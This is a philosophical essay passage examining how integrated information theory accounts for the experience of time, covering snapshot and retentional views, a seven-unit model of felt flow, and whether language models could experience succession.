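The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory makes a more definite claim about time. Its proponents start with features they think every experience has, which they call axioms, and ask what a physical system must be like to account for them. For example, every experience is unified, so the system must affect itself as a whole, in a way that can't be reduced to the separate effects of its parts. A quantity called Φ (phi) measures how irreducible the system is in this sense. The proponents then identify each experience with the structure of causes and effects within such a system.

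Exclusion, one of the axioms in Tononi's *Integrated information theory* (2015), is that each experience is definite in its content and its timescale. Tononi says that each of his own experiences takes in about a hundred milliseconds, not a few milliseconds or several hours. The corresponding physical claim is that among overlapping sets of neurons, and among all the timescales on which they act, only the combination with the highest Φ is conscious.

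Tononi and Koch (2015) suggest that successive experiences should occupy separate windows of time. If some neurons produced one experience between 0 and 100 milliseconds and another between 50 and 150 milliseconds, what they did in the shared 50 milliseconds would count twice. With separate windows, the "seemingly continuous" stream of consciousness would be "a discrete succession of 'snapshots'". The preprint, *Consciousness* (2014), has the same note and adds that each snapshot contains motion and other dynamic percepts. These snapshots therefore differ from the static ones that Chuard defends.

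This argument counts against Foster and Dainton, who hold that successive experiences share parts, because the shared part would belong to two experiences at once. It is compatible with consciousness having no gaps, since one window could begin as the last one ends, and with neighbouring experiences presenting some of the same events. It depends on a rule for counting causes, not on anything we notice about our experience. Kent and Wittmann point out that in 2004 Tononi had left open whether experience is a series of snapshots or a continuous flow, and had allowed a single conscious moment to last up to two or three seconds.

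### A proposed axiom of time

Singhal, Mudumba and Srinivasan argue in *In search of lost time* (2022) that the snapshots undermine the theory's main claim. If an experience is identical to a causal structure, every feature of the experience should have a counterpart in the structure. Experience seems continuous, but the structures come one at a time, so the continuity has no counterpart and must be an illusion.

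They also use James's distinction. A snapshot with dynamic content might present one thing as following another, but across two snapshots there is only a succession of experiences. They give the example of three beats with noise between them. If each beat and each burst of noise fills its own window, the windows alternate between beat and noise. Yet we hear the beats as following one another, so something must connect windows that are not adjacent. They take another example from Grush, in which a melody repeats the same five notes in three successive bars. The notes sound different in the third bar because of what came before, though a window of a tenth of a second is far too short to include the earlier bars.

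Singhal and colleagues therefore propose a new axiom, that experience occurs to us as a temporal whole, which is always extended, continuous and directed. Hunt had already called for a time axiom in *Taking Time Seriously in Tononi's Integrated Information Theory* (2016), arguing that the passage of time is part of normal experience. Tononi does not include one because he requires an axiom to hold for every experience, and some people describe timeless experiences, for instance in deep meditation. Singhal and colleagues reply that people also describe these states as lacking content and structure, which would threaten the existing axioms too. They add that a state that seems timeless might still persist through time.

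Their reply is fair, but the axiom is ambiguous. If it means that we always experience a stretch of time, retentional theorists can accept it, and so could a theory on which experiences are brief. If it means that experiences themselves unfold continuously, it assumes the view that extensional theorists have tried to establish by argument. An axiom would also only require a theory to account for succession, so we would still need the account.

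### Felt flow as a structure

Tononi and his colleagues have offered an account of succession without adding an axiom to integrated information theory. *Why does time feel the way it does?* (Comolatti, Grasso and Tononi, 2024) treats the flow of time as a common but not universal feature of experience. *Consciousness as Intrinsic Structure* (Grasso, Hendren and Tononi, 2026) gives a shorter version of the account and compares it with chemistry, which explains many compounds by a few elements and the ways they combine.

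Grasso and colleagues start with a single experience. When we hear the fourth note of Beethoven's Fifth Symphony, the three before it still seem to be present, though further back. Any stretch we can pick out within this present is a "moment", such as one note, or two notes with the pause between them. Each moment seems to point away from itself, from now towards then. Except at the limits, moments contain shorter moments and belong to longer ones. Neighbouring moments overlap, the part they share is a moment, and together they make up a longer one. Grasso and colleagues say that a moment with no shorter moments inside it would feel like an instant, and that without overlap, successive moments would seem unrelated, with no definite interval between them.

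The next step is to find a physical system whose causes and effects have the same arrangement. The model is a row of seven units, A to G, each either on or off. Each unit connects strongly to its neighbour on one side and weakly to its neighbour on the other. Signals from the ear arrive through a delay line, which is outside the conscious system. A new sound turns on G, and its signal then moves one place towards A about every 30 milliseconds, so the row records about the last 210 milliseconds. If only D and G are on, one sound has just arrived and another arrived about 90 milliseconds before it.

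Comolatti and colleagues argue that this record is not yet an experience of time, because a delay line represents time only to someone who already knows what time is. They look instead at what the state of each group of units implies about the rest of the row. A group's cause is the set of units whose previous state it specifies most strongly, and its effect is the set whose next state it specifies most strongly. In a grid with equal connections in both directions, which they think underlies our experience of space, a group's cause and effect are the same units. In the directed row, the cause lies nearer to G, the "now" end, and the effect nearer to A, the "then" end. This asymmetry corresponds to the way a moment points from now towards then.

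| Group of units | Stretch it covers | Cause | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDEF | 30 to 150 ms ago | D, E, F | C, D, E |
| BCDE | 60 to 180 ms ago | C, D, E | B, C, D |
| CDE (shared by both) | 60 to 150 ms ago | D, E | C, D |
| BCDEF (both together) | 30 to 180 ms ago | C, D, E, F | B, C, D, E |

The effect of CDEF falls on exactly the units that form the cause of BCDE, whereas the effect of BCDE and the cause of CDEF share only D. This difference makes CDEF the later moment and BCDE the earlier. The model also contains their overlap and their combination (last two rows of the table). Of the 127 possible groups of units, 79 have causes and effects that do not reduce to those of their parts. Groups of neighbours have the same pattern of relations throughout the row of units.

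All of these relations belong to one state of the row, which lasts about 30 milliseconds. So on this theory, the feeling of flow is a fixed structure, and nothing has to flow while we have it. Grasso and colleagues say, in James's terms, that an experience can contain a "feeling of succession" without being a "succession of feelings".

### Is this an experience of succession?

Comolatti and colleagues say that their account takes something from the snapshot, retentional and extensional accounts. But they describe an experience that lasts 30 milliseconds and presents 210 milliseconds, as a retentional theorist would. Their account improves on Prosser's dynamic snapshots in one respect, since it covers a jump from C to D, where the pitch has no rate of change. It also answers Kent and Wittmann's complaint about length, because how long the present seems depends on how many units are in the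 row. At 30 milliseconds a unit, a row of 100 units would cover three seconds.

James complained that his rivals never showed why the order should be one of time, and the same complaint applies here. An order that runs one way from end to end could just as well be an order of pitch or size. Proponents answer that the feeling of flow is identical to this kind of causal structure, so nothing further connects the two. But if the seven units received signals from seven places along someone's arm, and the same units were on, their relations to one another would be unchanged. By this reasoning, the person would feel the flow of time and not a line of touches. Proponents could accept this, since they hold that the structure's meaning doesn't depend on anything outside it. Anyone else has a reason to want independent evidence that the feeling and the structure are identical.

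Nobody has yet found such grids in the brain and shown that our experience of time depends on them, though Comolatti and colleagues suggest looking in areas that process sound, speech and music. They predict that artificially activating units near the "then" end should make a stimulus seem to have happened earlier, and that changing the strength of the connections should alter the felt flow of time even if activity stays the same. Testing these predictions would distinguish the theory from one on which only activity matters, but an experimenter would first have to locate the grid. Nor can anyone calculate the full structure for a realistic number of units, since a row of 100 has more than 10³⁰ possible groups.

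### From one experience to the next

Even if the account is right about a single experience, hearing a song takes many experiences, and Singhal and colleagues asked what connects one to the next. In the seven-unit model, the state 30 milliseconds later holds the same record shifted by one place, with the oldest part gone and a new part added, as in James's series of letters. Neighbouring experiences therefore present mostly the same events. The earlier state also helps to cause the later one, but only slightly, because sensory signals mainly set each unit's state. But no single experience contains both the earlier and the later one, and Comolatti and colleagues treat the earlier structures as no longer actual.

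This largely answers the example of the three beats. If one experience covers the first two beats and a later one covers the second and third, the listener hears each beat follow the one before it, whatever noise comes between them. For one experience to cover two beats half a second apart, the row would need at least 18 units. She would know that the third beat came after the first by remembering the first, as Russell thought. The account would explain her sense that the song never breaks off in the same way as other retentional accounts.

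It is less clear how separate these experiences are. In the 2015 argument, each had its own window. According to the 2024 paper, a new structure exists, in principle, at every tick of clock time, far more often than once every 30 milliseconds, although neighbouring structures will be identical or nearly so. Windows of 30 milliseconds that start at every tick would overlap almost completely, which the 2015 argument seemed to rule out. Perhaps the idea is that nothing counts twice if only one structure exists at a time. On either version, each experience is a whole and none is part of another, so the theory allows an experience of succession in a stream of separate experiences.

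### Language models

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, produce text one small piece at a time, with a separate computation for each. An engineer could pause the process for an hour between two pieces without changing the text. In *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, Shanahan (2025) asks how we might describe time for such a system if we came to call it conscious.

Shanahan argues that a model's separate steps need not make it like James's glow-worm, which lights only the present point. Each computation draws on the conversation so far and serves to predict what comes next, so nothing in the design excludes an awareness of the just-past and the about-to-come, as in James's saddle-back present. He also thinks there may be no fact of the matter, and offers his images as poetry. In these images, human experiences are like a string of pearls, each much like the last, while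 a model's would be like beads of random colours. Because change shows up only against a stable background, the model's experience would lack change as we know it.

Shanahan is right that working in separate steps does not settle whether a system experiences succession, since having separate experiences does not settle it for people either. But using earlier words shows only that the past affects the present step, which is also true of a program that tracks aircraft. Integrated information theory suggests a more negative answer. Tononi and Koch suspected that an ordinary digital computer, whatever its software, would amount to many tiny systems with very little integrated information, each working at the speed of the computer's clock. It is hard to see how any of these systems could experience one word as following another.
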